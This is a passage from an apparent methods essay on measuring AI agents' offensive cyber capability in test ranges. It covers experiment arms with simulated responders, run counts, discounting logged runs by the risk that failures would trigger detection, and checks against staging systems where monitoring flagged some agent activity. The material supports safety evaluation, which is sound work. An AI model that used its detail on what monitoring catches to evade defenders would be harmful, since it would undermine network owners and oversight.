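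Adding the responder to the lasting damage shows how much detection and response reduce the agent's success. If the four success rates were 60%, 55%, 45% and 20%, the warning would lower success by 5 percentage points, lasting damage by another 10 and the responder by another 25. The range would overstate the agent's chances by a factor of three, mainly because nobody was defending it. If the rates were 60%, 58%, 55% and 50%, the lack of consequences for failure would make little difference for this agent and this victim.

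Both arms should include the same warning. If only the lasting-damage arm included it, the arms would differ in both instructions and consequences, and an evaluator could not tell which had caused a difference in results. The warning should instruct the agent to act as if failures have lasting consequences, without claiming that they do. If it made that claim, an agent in the warning-only arm might see a crashed service return at once, conclude that the claim was false and stop being careful. Even an agent given the instruction may become less careful after seeing this, so its behaviour early in the run is the most informative.

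### How many runs the experiment needs

Evaluators often run an agent ten times on a range, which is too few for this experiment. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 31% to 83%. This interval uses the Wilson method, which gives slightly narrower intervals than the exact method used earlier. If an agent's true success rate were 60% in one arm and 30% in another, ten runs in each would show a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time.

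The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of runs needed per arm is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

With 60% and 30%, this gives about 40 runs per arm, or 160 for all four. At AISI's figure of $85 for a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6, the tokens would cost about $13,600. Adjusting for the experiment's three comparisons would raise the number to about 52 runs per arm.

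Detecting smaller differences requires far more runs. Telling a 60% success rate from a 45% one takes about 170 runs per arm, and the whole experiment would cost almost $58,000. An evaluator with less money could drop the lasting-damage arm and compare only the other three. That would still show how much damage and response reduce success together, but not how much each contributes.

Other measurements need fewer runs than the success rate. If an agent averages 40 failed actions per run, with a standard deviation of 15, about ten runs per arm would be enough to detect a fall to 20. The number of completed steps is also more informative than pass or fail, particularly if the agent almost always or almost never finishes the range.

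### Discounting runs that already exist

Evaluators can get a rough estimate without new runs if they have kept their logs. For every successful run, they list the failed actions and estimate the probability $h_i$ that each would have ended a real operation. A run with no risky failures counts as one success, and every other successful run counts as the probability that the intruder would have survived all its failures. Over $N$ runs, including the unsuccessful ones, the discounted score is

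$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{successful runs}}\ \prod_i(1-h_i).$$

If a successful run contained 30 errors on the agent's own machine, 8 failed logins with a 1% risk each and 2 crashes with a 20% risk each, it would count as $0.99^8\times0.8^2\approx0.59$ of a success. The 30 errors carry no risk, so they don't change the result.

This method also takes into account that some runs are much cleaner than others. Imagine that an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs, with 5, 12, 20, 40, 60 and 103 risky failures. The average is 40, as in the earlier example, but the discounted scores are higher than if every successful run had contained exactly 40:

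| Risk per failure | Discounted score with uneven failures | Discounted score with 40 failures in every successful run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% | 49% |
| 2% | 32% | 27% |
| 5% | 19% | 8% |

At a 5% risk per failure, the run with the fewest failures counts as 0.77 of a success and the run with the most counts as less than 0.01. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of failures in each run, not only the average.

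An evaluator could instead end the run with probability $h$ after each failure. If the agent doesn't know about this rule, the average result is the same as with discounting. But this wastes runs and adds random variation, whereas discounting lets the evaluator recalculate the score for several values of $h$.

The logs come from runs in which failures had no consequences, so discounting them understates the ability of an agent that would have been more careful on a real network. Running the agent again with the warning and discounting the new logs would correct much of this error and would still not require a responder.

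Other errors go in the opposite direction, making the predicted success rate too high. Like the earlier formulas, the method leaves out successful actions that set off an alert and ignores that the risk may grow as alerts accumulate. It also leaves out crashes that close a useful route without ending the operation. The four-arm experiment would show how serious these errors are. If discounting the warning-only runs predicted a 25% success rate and the arm with the responder produced 24%, evaluators could have more confidence in the discounting method. A result of 10% would suggest that the assumed risks were too low or that the omitted effects matter.

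### Calibrating crashes and responses

The estimates for crashes are the easiest to improve. Core Security, a company that employed two of the researchers who wrote the 2013 planning paper, ran every exploit in its main product each night in a laboratory with more than 748 virtual machines. Sarraute and colleagues used such tests to measure how long exploits take and how often they work under different conditions. A similar laboratory could record how often each exploit crashes its target and whether the service comes back.

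A laboratory can't show how people would respond, and CISA's assessments and the other field evidence allow widely different values for the termination risk. A cyber range should therefore include at least two or three versions of the responder, from someone who rarely reads alerts to a dedicated night shift. A ranking of AI models is more trustworthy if it stays the same with every version.

Simulated defenders can easily be too alert. In the CAGE entries that Claypoole and colleagues examined, the defenders generally removed the attacker from a machine within one or two time steps, partly because there was little else to distract them. A responder in a quiet range can treat every alert as an attack and nearly always be right. In real networks, according to research cited by Prinos and Brush, analysts receive 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01%, or about 2 to 13, relate to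 real attacks.

In CAGE Challenge 4, simulated employees can set off false alarms, and the defender loses points for preventing the employees from working. Restoring a machine takes five time steps. A range for language-model agents needs similar background activity, and the disruption from isolating a busy server should count against the responder, because otherwise the best defence is to disconnect everything.

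Before testing any agent, the designer can check the responder by running the range for a day with only the simulated employees. If the responder isolates 30 harmless machines, it is too sensitive for most companies. The designer can then add a few scripted mistakes, such as a crash or a burst of wrong passwords, and measure how often and how quickly the responder acts.

### Range faults and agent failures

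A range can also break by itself, and an evaluator may mistake this for the agent's failure. The leftover alerts in the commercial EDR study are one example. A virtual machine may also fail to start, or the agent's connection to the range may drop.

Prinos and Brush run seven automatic checks before each experiment, including whether every machine is reachable and whether the login details still work. An attack range also needs a check that the goal can be reached. Before each run, a script can carry out the known solution on a separate copy of the range, so the test doesn't disturb the copy the agent will use. After a failed run, the evaluator can examine the broken machine to find out whether the agent caused the problem.

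An evaluator who discards every run in which a service crashed also discards the failures they wanted to study. They should therefore set the exclusion rule before the first run and have someone who doesn't know which arm a run belongs to apply it. When the cause of a crash remains unclear, the evaluator can report the result with and without that run.

### Checks on live and staging systems

A range can be internally consistent and still misrepresent real networks. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the range with a real system whose owner has agreed to the test. Many companies have a staging system, a separate copy of a service where they try out changes before customers see them, and an agent can make mistakes there without harming anyone.

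AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes such a test. The staging version of AISI's research platform had the same detection systems and defences as the version its researchers use, but no real data. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use login credentials and unexpected network traffic. A range designer who knew only that the platform had "monitoring" could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how much of the agent's activity would be detected.

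To use such a test as a check, the designer should first build a range with the same monitoring and predict which of the agent's actions will raise an alert. If the range flagged 40% of failed logins and the staging system flagged 5%, with the other steps in the chain unchanged, the range would overstate the termination risk from failed logins by a factor of eight. The designer could then correct the alert rules and repeat the comparison with different actions, so that the range doesn't just reproduce the results used to adjust it.

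A staging system is less useful for checking human behaviour, because fewer people depend on it and they may not complain when it goes down. AISI reports which activity its monitoring flagged but not how quickly anyone acted on it. To measure response times, an evaluator needs an authorised test on a live network. The network's ordinary defenders shouldn't know about the test, but a small group of informed staff should be able to stop the agent. The agent should cause only harmless failures, such as locking test accounts, and crashes should be tested only in the laboratory. The evaluator can then compare the response times with the delays in the range and replace the designer's guesses with measured values.
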